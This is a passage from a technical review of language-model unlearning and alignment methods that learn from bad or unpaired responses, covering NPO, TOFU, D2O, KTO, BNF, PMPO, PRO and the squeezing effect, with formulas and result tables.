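up to constants that do not depend on $t$. Gradient ascent moves in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves with its logarithm.

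A simplified version shows where the logarithm comes from. Let $d$ be the distance that one example's score has moved. Under gradient ascent, $d$ grows at a constant rate, so $d = t$. Under NPO, the weight shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\beta d}$ once the model has mostly forgotten the example. If $d$ grows at exactly that rate, the solution is

$$d = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + \beta t).$$

Gradient ascent moves 1,000 units in 1,000 steps and a million units in a million steps. Over the same numbers of steps, NPO moves 6.9 and 13.8 units with β = 1, and 46 and 115 units with β = 0.1.

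NPO therefore diverges too, and the theorem shows only that it does so exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable, because unlearning tries to undo earlier training. The theorem covers only changes on the forget set, but catastrophic collapse does the most harm by destroying the model's answers to everything else. The theorem also assumes near-orthogonal inputs, which rules out most interference even between forgotten examples, whereas a language model's examples share grammar, vocabulary and many internal features.

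In a small simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,200 artificial examples, had it unlearn 200 of them, and compared it with a classifier trained only on the other 1,000. Under gradient ascent, the classifier's predictions on the retained examples kept drifting away from the comparison model's, even with an extra loss term for the retained data. Under NPO with that term, the drift was slow and levelled off. DPO with randomly chosen preferred labels behaved similarly, so the stability in this simulation did not depend on removing the preferred response.

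### How TOFU measures forgetting

The main test of NPO used *TOFU*, a benchmark from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, for a total of 4,000. The authors don't exist, so a model's only source of information about them is this dataset. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

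The target is a retrained model that learned only about the remaining authors. For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues compute the truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

Both probabilities are adjusted for length. For example, one question is about the genre in which an author named Carmen Montenegro writes. The correct answer names historical fiction, and one wrong answer is the same sentence with "romance" instead. If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.02 and the correct one has 0.1, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests that the answer is still stored in the model.

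A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the retrained model, and its p-value is the benchmark's measure of forget quality. A low p-value means that the two sets of ratios clearly differ, so the unlearning has failed. Zhang and colleagues counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A second measure, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, so one score near zero pulls the whole measure down.

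A p-value above 0.05 does not prove that the models are the same, and it is easier to reach with fewer questions. Forgetting two authors gives only 40 questions. By the usual approximation, the test then detects a difference only if the two distributions differ by about 30 percentage points at some value of the ratio. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues used, it detects a difference of about 11 points. Passing the test after forgetting 10% of the data is therefore a considerably stronger result than passing it after forgetting 1%.

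Maini and colleagues tried four methods on two models, including gradient ascent on its own and with a term for the retained data. None passed the threshold, even on the 1% forget set. On larger forget sets, the methods that reached high forget quality made the models unusable, and some models began to write gibberish after two passes through the data. One unlearned model described an author's plans as a series "behind running running running".

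### NPO's results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues ran NPO and a range of other methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, making ten passes through the forget set and averaging over five runs. They tested NPO alone and with a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the data that the model should keep. They also extended the benchmark to much larger forget sets:

| Share forgotten | Authors | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
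| 1% | 2 | Three versions of NPO were nearly perfect, and some other methods also passed 0.05 |
| 5% | 10 | Only versions of NPO passed |
| 10% | 20 | Only NPO with a retain loss passed while largely preserving utility |
| 20% and 30% | 40 and 60 | Only NPO with a retain loss passed |
| 50% | 100 | About 0.001 with equal weights, above 0.05 with five times the weight on the retain loss |
| 90% | 180 | Above 0.05 with twelve times the weight on the retain loss |

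In the last two cases, the reweighted version also kept model utility above 0.55. For every forget set larger than 10%, Zhang and colleagues computed forget quality only on the original 20 authors, because the benchmark had suitable reworded and wrong answers for those authors.

Some baselines passed at 1% here but not in Maini and colleagues' experiments, possibly because Zhang and colleagues checked the model after every step at this size. Gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then got much worse. The comparison also showed each method at its best point in training, which favours methods that collapse soon afterwards. NPO's forget quality levelled off after several passes, so its results depended less on stopping at the right time.

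Stability matters because developers usually can't measure forget quality this way. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* that the test needs a retrained model, and a developer who had one would not need to unlearn anything.

A retrained model makes up an answer when asked about an author it doesn't know, so the forget quality of gradient ascent falls when the model collapses into gibberish. The model trained using NPO with a retain loss also made up answers. When asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, it replaced the correct name, Hina Ameen, with Adeel Ahmed Riaz. The model trained using gradient ascent with a retain loss produced a string of "narr".

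### Refusals as artificial preferred responses

Developers can also use DPO for unlearning if they invent a preferred response. The obvious choice is a refusal, which fits any question and costs nothing to write. Zhang and colleagues paired each answer in the forget set with "I don't know" or a similar phrase, marking the refusal as preferred. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the refusals alone, a method from Maini and colleagues, who had written 100 versions of "I don't know". (Maini and colleagues named that method "preference optimization", although its loss contains no comparison. They had tried DPO itself but found it unstable.)

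These are some of the answers that Zhang and colleagues' models gave after unlearning. Every method in the table also used a retain loss:

| Method | Occupations of a forgotten author's parents | First US president |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Occupational therapist and meteorologist | George Washington |
| Gradient ascent | "narr narr narr…" | George Washington, followed by repeated words |
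| NPO | Blacksmith and midwife | George Washington |
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | A refusal | George Washington |
| DPO with refusals | A refusal | "I don't know that." |

The DPO model had learned to refuse too many questions. The preferred response in almost every pair was a refusal, so training made refusals more likely after many different questions, and none of the pairs included a question the model should answer. The retain loss supplied such questions, but they were all about invented authors. The model still gave a fluent but vague answer about the books of one author it was supposed to remember.

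Supervised fine-tuning on refusals gave arguably the best answers in the table, yet it failed the forget-quality test on the larger forget sets. The test rewards similarity to a retrained model, which would guess rather than refuse. Someone who wants their personal details removed might well prefer a refusal to an invented job for their mother. Yao and colleagues likewise argued that no answer is better than a wrong one. When the goal is to remove personal details, TOFU's measure of forgetting therefore favours NPO for behaviour that many people would not want.

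However, Maini and colleagues warn that a model can refuse to answer a question about someone while still storing the facts. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found some evidence of this using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. Of the 12 methods it compared, those that trained models to refuse were less effective at unlearning than the others when the test was multiple choice.

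Yao and colleagues got better results when they replaced the random answers with the refusal "I can't assist it." As the earlier table shows, training with refusals matched gradient ascent's low rate of harmful answers without its repetitive output. But this gave every harmful prompt a target response, so their method no longer trained on undesirable responses alone.

### NPO in later benchmarks

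NPO has become a standard baseline. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, includes it and describes it as more stable than gradient ascent with a retain loss. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses it for comparison on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books. Its tests use newer models from the Llama and Qwen families.

NPO no longer leads the rankings, however. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* divided 12 methods into three families and ranked them by how well they removed hazardous knowledge and preserved other abilities. The best method in NPO's family was SimNPO, a variant without a reference model. The difference between the two may be small, since their error ranges overlapped in nine out of ten comparisons in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026).

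RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted material instead of lowering the probability of particular responses, often preserves more of the model's other abilities. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested both methods on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B. Lower leakage is better, and higher utility is better:

| Method | Leakage, direct questions | Leakage, indirect questions | Utility on retained authors | Utility on general knowledge |
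|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 8.50 | 3.15 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| RMU | 4.00 | 14.55 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

NPO damaged the model's knowledge of authors it was meant to remember, but the model leaked much less when asked indirectly about the forgotten authors. Both methods ran with default settings, so tuning might narrow the gaps.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, found a larger loss of ability. They made a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr unlearn hazardous biology, then had a DeepSeek model grade its answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 10:

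| Method | Readability | Specificity | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 5.53 | 3.45 | 3.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 1.71 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 7.15 | 6.42 | 5.86 |

The model trained with NPO avoided the total collapse caused by gradient ascent but still lost most of its ability to answer. The grades are only a rough guide, since the model trained with RMU scored well above the one that had unlearned nothing.

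NPO also scored close to zero for unlearning quality. This score is weak evidence of how much the model forgot, because the grader scored responses on clear refusals and helpful alternatives, which nothing in the NPO loss teaches a model to write. Liao and colleagues' own method did much better on this measure, but it had the advantage of training on explained refusals written by a DeepSeek model.

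The individual examples are harder to dismiss. The NPO model output meaningless repeated characters when asked a biology question of the kind it was meant to unlearn, but it gave the information when asked in Spanish.

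## Alignment methods that do without human-labelled pairs

NPO trains the model on undesirable responses without giving it good ones to imitate. This can be enough for unlearning, but alignment methods that drop human-labelled pairs need another source of good behaviour. They use the model's own answers, good examples from other prompts, or what the reference model already does well.

### D2O and the model's own answers

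Distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), the method from Duan and colleagues, uses human labels only for bad responses. The model itself writes $K$ other responses to each prompt, and the loss compares their average log-ratio with that of the bad response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \bar R_{\text{own}} - \alpha R_{\text{bad}}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar R_{\text{own}}$ is the average log-ratio of the model's own responses, $R_{\text{bad}}$ is the log-ratio of the bad response, and α and β are constants, both 0.1 in the experiments. If $\bar R_{\text{own}}$ is 1 and $R_{\text{bad}}$ is −9, the margin is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and the loss is 0.31. With one sample and α equal to β, this is the DPO loss with a machine-written preferred response. Averaging over more samples limits the damage when one of them is harmful. In tests with different numbers of samples $K$, even one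 sample made the model less harmful but also much less helpful, and results were best with nine samples.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 bad responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. These were the rejected responses in human-labelled pairs, so the labels came from comparisons even though their method, D2O, ignored the preferred responses. In the main experiment, the model wrote 11 samples per prompt, with extra instructions, including moral ones, that made its answers more varied and less harmful.

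Lower harmfulness scores and higher helpfulness scores are better. Reward models trained on the same safety dataset produced both scores. GPT-4 judged the comparisons used to calculate win rates and could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

| Training of Alpaca-7B | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
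| Gradient ascent on the bad responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO on 14,000 human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO on the full set of human-labelled pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40% |
| DPO on bad responses paired with the model's own | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

D2O reduced harmfulness more than DPO did, even though DPO was trained on the full set, which had about 23 times as many human labels. Two human raters also compared the models' answers to 200 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They found D2O's answers less harmful than DPO's and about as helpful.

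Duan and colleagues describe this as alignment with only human-labelled negative examples. That is accurate about the human labels, but their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, show how much the rest of the data contributed:

| Version of D2O | Harmfulness | Win rate against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −4.27 | 62% |
| Without the model's own responses | −0.91 | 34% |
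| With its own responses, but without the extra instructions | 1.09 | 22% |

Without the model's own responses, the loss is essentially NPO's, and harmfulness falls by less than half as much. Removing only the instructions is even worse, leaving the model almost as harmful as before training. This is probably because Alpaca often answers these prompts harmfully without instructions, so raising the probability of those answers counteracts the negative examples. Much of the positive signal therefore came from the instructions. They replaced the human-preferred responses with a written description of good behaviour, which is far cheaper but works only if the model can already follow it.

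The DPO run on the model's own responses supports this reading. It used the same data as D2O, arranged in ordinary pairs, and achieved about three-quarters of D2O's reduction in harmfulness with no loss of helpfulness. D2O's averaging reduced harmfulness further, but helpfulness fell from −11.86 to −13.17.

Good examples restored helpfulness in a separate experiment with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Duan and colleagues had the model correct its own answers, filtered the results with GPT-4o, and added the best ones to D2O's training data. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35. The bad examples and the model's own samples had already removed most of the harm that this training could remove.

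A developer can also build preference pairs by starting with the preferred responses. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) takes these from a supervised fine-tuning dataset, has the model generate the rejected responses, and then trains with DPO. This method needs no human comparisons either, but someone has to supply the good responses.

### KTO and the reference point

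Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses responses labelled good or bad, but doesn't need both kinds for the same prompt. Earlier methods could also learn from such labels. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023) mentions unlikelihood training and a stronger successor, the Cringe loss, and extends the Cringe loss to pairs.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their starting point from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. KTO applies this to single responses. Writing $R$ for a response's log-ratio, the losses are

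$$\text{desirable: } \lambda_D\bigl[1 - \sigma(\beta(R - z_0))\bigr], \qquad \text{undesirable: } \lambda_U\bigl[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - R))\bigr],$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the weight of each kind of label. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the trained model's own outputs. DPO compares a response with the other half of its pair, and KTO compares it with this average.

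Suppose a good response has a log-ratio of 10, $z_0$ is 2, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. The loss is $1 - \sigma(0.8)$, or 0.31. If training had raised the log-ratios of the model's outputs in general, so that $z_0$ was also 10, the loss would be 0.5, the same as before training. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes good responses from its usual output.

Measuring $z_0$ exactly would require generating many responses, so KTO estimates it from the training batch. It matches each prompt with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched responses, and replaces the average with zero if it is negative. The mismatched pairs need no labels because KTO uses them only to estimate how far the model has moved overall from the reference model.

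KTO pushes hardest on a response when its log-ratio equals $z_0$, and the push weakens as the log-ratio moves away from $z_0$ in either direction. At β = 0.1, a response whose log-ratio is 50 above or below $z_0$ receives less than 3% of the maximum push. Like NPO, KTO therefore pushes less on a bad response as it becomes very unlikely. If $z_0$ is zero and the bad response is already very unlikely, the two losses are almost proportional. Unlike NPO, KTO also pushes only weakly on a bad response that has become much more likely. This helps if the response was mislabelled, but it also means that KTO can learn little from examples that are merely difficult.

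Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. For KTO, they split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. After supervised fine-tuning, the two methods performed about equally well. Without it, KTO did significantly better on Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO.

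Splitting preference pairs still leaves each prompt with a good and a bad response, which might help KTO even though its loss doesn't match them. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by keeping only one response per prompt. The GSM8K score was still 50.0%. On another dataset, this removed 72% of the training data, and KTO's win rate was 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on all the pairs. Each win rate has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the result doesn't establish that KTO was better, but it is good evidence that the matching wasn't essential.

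KTO also needed few desirable responses. Llama-7B still did better with KTO than with DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable responses, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones. But they gave each remaining desirable response 13.33 times the weight of an undesirable one, so the desirable responses had a third more weight in total. For most tasks, they recommend giving desirable responses 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, though undesirable responses may need more weight when the goal is to prevent toxic output. In a test with equal numbers of each, halving the weight on desirable responses cut the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5.

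Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that human preferences are too complex to specify fully, whereas prohibitions are separate rules that a model can learn one by one. Cheng cites D2O and KTO in support and attributes KTO's success partly to giving losses extra weight. But KTO weights good and bad examples equally by default, and its recommended settings usually favour good ones. D2O's ablations are also poor evidence that bad examples alone are enough. Cheng's narrower proposal, to use prohibitions for safety and accuracy and preferences for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, fits the Phi-3-mini results better.

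KTO and DPO also handle disagreement among labelers differently. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model is 100 times as likely to write B. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimal solution multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58, so the trained model still writes B more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that a KTO update with equal weights raises A relative to B in such a case. They suggest KTO when labels are noisy or contradictory, and DPO when preference pairs have little of either problem.

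### A brake on each token

*As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss, which limits training updates for each token instead of for the whole response. "Negative feedback" here has its engineering meaning, a process that slows itself down, and doesn't refer to bad labels.

BNF resembles supervised fine-tuning with the sign reversed for bad responses. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model towards a target that gives the recorded token a probability of 100%. BNF lowers that target once the token has become less likely than it was under the reference model. If the token's probability is $p$ and its reference probability is $p_{\text{ref}}$, the push on its score has strength

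$$\begin{cases} p\,\dfrac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if } p < p_{\text{ref}}, \\[2mm] 1 - p & \text{if } p \ge p_{\text{ref}}, \end{cases}$$

before the loss divides it by the length of the response. For a token with a reference probability of 0.5, the push starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.1 when the probability reaches 0.1, and to 0.01 when the probability reaches 0.01. In gradient ascent, the push would have grown to 0.9 and then 0.99. BNF also has no β to tune.

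Mao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs from UltraFeedback prompts, then repeated the experiment after randomly deleting one response from every pair. WildBench and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge chat answers:

| Training | WildBench score | Arena-Hard win rate, adjusted for length | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 33.9% | 78.5% |
| DPO | 39.5 | 60.4% | 70.5% |
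| KTO | 34.7 | 45.4% | 78.8% |
| BNF, both responses | 37.5 | 54.8% | 77.0% |
| BNF, one response per prompt | 36.0 | 49.3% | 80.1% |

BNF kept most of the improvement in chat without any pairs. Deleting half of each pair also halved the number of responses, so the lower chat scores in the last row could be due to the smaller dataset rather than the missing comparisons. The remaining data still had roughly equal numbers of good and bad responses. KTO preserved maths ability but scored well below DPO in chat, a less favourable result than Ethayarajh and colleagues reported.

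### PMPO and the rest of the reference model

*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) introduces PMPO, a method that works with good responses, bad responses or a mixture. It trains the model to imitate the good part of the reference model's output. With good responses, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With only bad responses, PMPO starts from everything the reference model writes and subtracts the bad part.

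Suppose the reference model answers the question about the sky with "blue" half the time, "green" 30% of the time and "grey" 20% of the time, and only "green" is bad. Imitating the good answers means maximising

$$0.5 \log \pi(\text{blue}) + 0.2 \log \pi(\text{grey}).$$

If nobody has labelled the good answers, adding and subtracting a term for "green" gives the same quantity in a form that needs only the bad label:

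$$\bigl[0.5 \log \pi(\text{blue}) + 0.3 \log \pi(\text{green}) + 0.2 \log \pi(\text{grey})\bigr] - 0.3 \log \pi(\text{green})$$

The part in brackets rewards the model for imitating the reference model as a whole. Apart from a constant, it equals minus the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model. The remaining term is gradient ascent on "green". Without the KL penalty, the objective would contain nothing about "blue" or "grey".

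In general, the objective for bad responses is to maximise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\ \text{bad}}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\bigr).$$

The derivation sets β to one divided by the share of bad responses, so β is about 3.3 in this example. The best model then answers "blue" 71% of the time, "grey" 29% and "green" never. PMPO treats every response as good unless it has a bad label. If "grey" were also wrong but nobody had labelled it, the model would give it more often than before. In practice, developers choose a single β for all prompts.

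Yao and colleagues had already combined gradient ascent with this form of KL penalty, but their model still gave repetitive replies to harmful prompts. They applied the penalty only to ordinary questions, so it didn't preserve the model's behaviour on harmful ones. PMPO applies the penalty to the same prompts as the bad responses. For language models, it calculates the divergence at each position from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including tokens that don't appear in the recorded response.

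Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that bad examples alone were enough to optimise some standard mathematical test functions. They then experimented with simulated robots, sampling four actions from the control program in each situation and using a learned estimate of future reward to label the best two as accepted and the worst two as rejected. Rejected actions alone were enough to teach simulated humanoids to stand, walk and run, but only when the penalty weight β was above about 1. When it was too low, performance could collapse quickly. Learning from accepted actions worked at every β they tried, including zero.

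They then used 140,000 recorded attempts to stack objects with a robot arm. A learned estimate of reward labelled the actions in the first 40,000 attempts as accepted or rejected:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all attempts | 24 |
| Imitate accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitate all attempts, with extra weight on accepted actions | 26 |
| Imitate all attempts and penalise rejected actions | 77 |
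| All three | 93 |

Penalising the rejected actions helped much more than emphasising the accepted ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the dataset to make this effect strong, by including few good actions in the labelled portion. The model also learned by imitating another 100,000 unlabelled attempts.

The language experiment used PMPO to train Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 500,000 chat prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model marked the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. Training on the rejected responses alone raised the average reward as long as β was high enough, although training on both kinds raised it faster. This shows that PMPO's loss can improve a language model without good examples. But the reward model had learned from human-labelled pairs, so comparisons still determined which responses counted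 as bad, and "rejected" again meant only worse than the alternatives.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, likewise treat the reference model as a mixture of good and bad behaviour. Their method, RDRO, learns from separate collections of good and bad responses. If a share α of the reference model's responses is good, the losses are

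$$\text{good: } (1+\alpha)\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right) - \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{bad: } (1-\alpha)\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

The loss for bad responses is the same as NPO's with β = 1, apart from a constant factor. The loss for good responses stops raising a response's probability once it reaches 1/α times its value under the reference model. If half of the reference model's responses are good, for example, the limit is twice the original probability, as expected, since removing the bad half doubles the probability available to the good half.

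An earlier method, DDRO, compared the good and bad collections directly. The ratio can become infinite for responses that occur in only one collection, and DDRO needed a KL penalty to keep the model from losing its existing abilities. The limit in RDRO makes that penalty unnecessary. Takahashi and colleagues also proved that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the trained model's responses approach the good collection. The proof assumes that the share of good responses is the same for every prompt, which is unlikely for a model that answers easy questions better than hard ones.

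### Splitting the DPO loss

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, went back to DPO and asked which part of its loss actually needs a pair. Let $d$ be the difference between the DPO rewards of two responses, $\hat r_1 - \hat r_2$, and let $p$ be the probability that people prefer the first one. The average DPO loss for the two responses separates into

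$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d) \;=\; \underbrace{-\left(p - \tfrac12\right)d}_{\text{feedback}} \;\underbrace{-\,\tfrac12\bigl[\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\bigr]}_{\text{regularizer}}.$$

This works because $\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$ equals $d$. If people always prefer the first response and $d$ is 1, the feedback term is −0.5 and the regularizer is 0.81. They add up to 0.31, the usual loss for a margin of 1.

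The feedback term contains a plain difference between two rewards, so it splits into one term per response. Each response then gets a score equal to the share of its comparisons it wins, minus one half. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons has a score of 0.2, and training raises its log-probability with a weight proportional to that score.

Scores can come from labels on single responses instead of comparisons. Guo and colleagues score a good label +½ and a bad label −½, then subtract the average from each so that the scores average zero. DPO's loss, once written in terms of scores, can therefore train a model on single labels.

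The regularizer doesn't use labels. It is lowest when $d$ is zero, which means training has changed both responses' probabilities by the same factor. In ordinary DPO, it covers only the two responses in each pair, so it has no effect if both become less likely together. According to Guo and colleagues, this limited coverage is the root cause of likelihood displacement. The full regularizer would compare every possible response with every other, including unlabelled ones.

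Proximalized preference optimization (PRO) approximates this by treating all the unlabelled responses as one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so the model doesn't have to generate anything to compute it. Suppose two labelled responses each start with a probability of 0.2, which leaves 0.6 for the hyper response. If both fall to 0.02, their rewards remain equal and DPO's regularizer doesn't change. But the hyper response rises to 0.96. The log-ratio of its new probability to its starting one is 0.47, compared with −2.30 for each labelled response, and PRO penalises this gap.

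The hyper response represents everything the model could write other than the labelled responses. Real responses of 50 tokens or more usually have such small probabilities that the hyper response starts with almost all the probability. Its log-ratio then stays close to zero unless the labelled responses become very likely. It is therefore similar to the imaginary response in NPO, except that it represents a definite set of responses.

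When all the labels are bad, PRO's feedback term disappears, because the average label is −½ and subtracting it gives every response a score of zero. PRO therefore still needs some variation in the labels, even though it doesn't need pairs. If 1% of the labels in a dataset are good, subtracting the average gives good responses a score of 0.99 and bad ones −0.01, so the few good examples are weighted heavily, as in KTO.

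Guo and colleagues tested such an imbalance by training Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. With the settings that had worked best on the full data, the win rates were:

| Data | PRO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of good responses, all bad responses | 5.6% | 22.6% |
| All good responses, 1% of bad responses | 48.9% | 48.3% |

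Removing nearly all the bad responses did little harm, but with nearly all the good ones removed, both models repeated themselves and produced meaningless tokens. Increasing β didn't solve the problem. PRO has another constant, which sets the strength of the regularizer. Raising it from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, higher than the 53.4% PRO had achieved with all the data. KTO has no such constant. It succeeded with one good example for every ten bad ones but not with one in a hundred, although the two experiments used different models and data.

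PRO did no worse when the pairs were split into single labels, with equal numbers of good and bad. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and tuned β for each method. PRO's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.5 with single labels and 20.2 with pairs, compared with 18.4 for DPO and 17.4 for KTO.

### Comparisons from 2026

The developers of a new method usually run the comparisons with older ones, and small differences in software or tuning can affect the outcome. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to avoid this by running many methods in the same software on the same Qwen 2.5 models. The models answered GSM8K's training problems themselves, and these answers supplied the pairs. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's correct solutions instead. These are the accuracies on the test problems:

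| Parameters | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 80.2% |

The 3-billion-parameter models scored badly mainly because they wrote answers in the wrong format. KTO did slightly better than DPO at two sizes and worse at the other two, so the 13.5-point advantage that Ethayarajh and colleagues found on GSM8K doesn't seem to be general. Some of the results come from a single training run, and differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Outside GSM8K, the choice of method changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on three general reasoning benchmarks by less than half a point.

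*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO and KTO on programming. Automatic tests sorted a pool of candidate programs into those that passed and those that failed. DPO needed a passing and a failing program for every problem, while KTO could also use programs without a counterpart. The two methods' results differed by at most 0.012 on each of seven scores.

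Both comparisons suggest that matching good and bad responses by prompt makes little difference when a developer has plenty of each. Neither tested KTO without good responses.

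## Where probability goes when only bad responses are penalised

Since probabilities add up to one, any probability a penalised response loses goes to other responses. Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify which ones, because both losses depend only on the bad response's probability. If that probability falls from 10% to 3%, the loss is the same whether the seven percentage points go to the correct answer, another wrong answer or gibberish. Where they go depends on how the network calculates probabilities and on which responses were already likely.

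### The squeezing effect

Softmax is the function that turns a language model's token scores, $z$, into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, calculated how one step of gradient ascent changes these scores. They simplified the problem by letting training change only the network's last layer. If the step penalises response $y$, the changes are

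$$\Delta z_y = -s\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i \ \text{ for every other response } i,$$

where $s$ is the step size. The penalised response's score falls and every other score rises, but the likeliest responses get the largest increases.

Suppose a model has four possible answers to the question about the sky, and a labeler marks "green" as wrong. A step of size 1 has this effect:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
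|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60% | +0.60 | 72.5% |
| Grey | 25% | +0.25 | 21.3% |
| Green (penalised) | 10% | −0.90 | 2.7% |
| Red | 5% | +0.05 | 3.5% |

Each probability in the last column is the starting probability times $e$ raised to the change in score, divided by the total of these products for all four answers. For "blue", the product is 0.60 × 1.82 = 1.09 and the total is 1.51, which gives about 72.5%.

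"Green" lost about 7 points, but "blue" gained more than 12. The rest of that gain came from "grey" and "red", which nobody had penalised. Their scores rose too, but by much less than that of "blue", so their probabilities fell. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that, in their simplified model, the penalised response always loses probability and the most likely of the other responses always gains. If the other responses are equally likely, they share the gain equally. If one of them has nearly all the probability, the rest tend to lose probability.

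The effect gets stronger when the penalised response is already unlikely. A second step takes only 2 more points from "green", but "blue" gains another 10, mostly from "grey" and "red". NPO's weight would shrink this second step, by more than half with β = 1, but the scores would still move in the same direction.

The outcome in the table is good because "blue" happens to be correct. Now suppose the model starts out giving "green" 60%, "blue" 25%, "grey" 10% and "red" 5%, and the labeler penalises "grey". The arithmetic is the same, so training on this accurate label makes the model worse by raising "green" to 72.5% and lowering "blue", the correct answer, to 21.3%.

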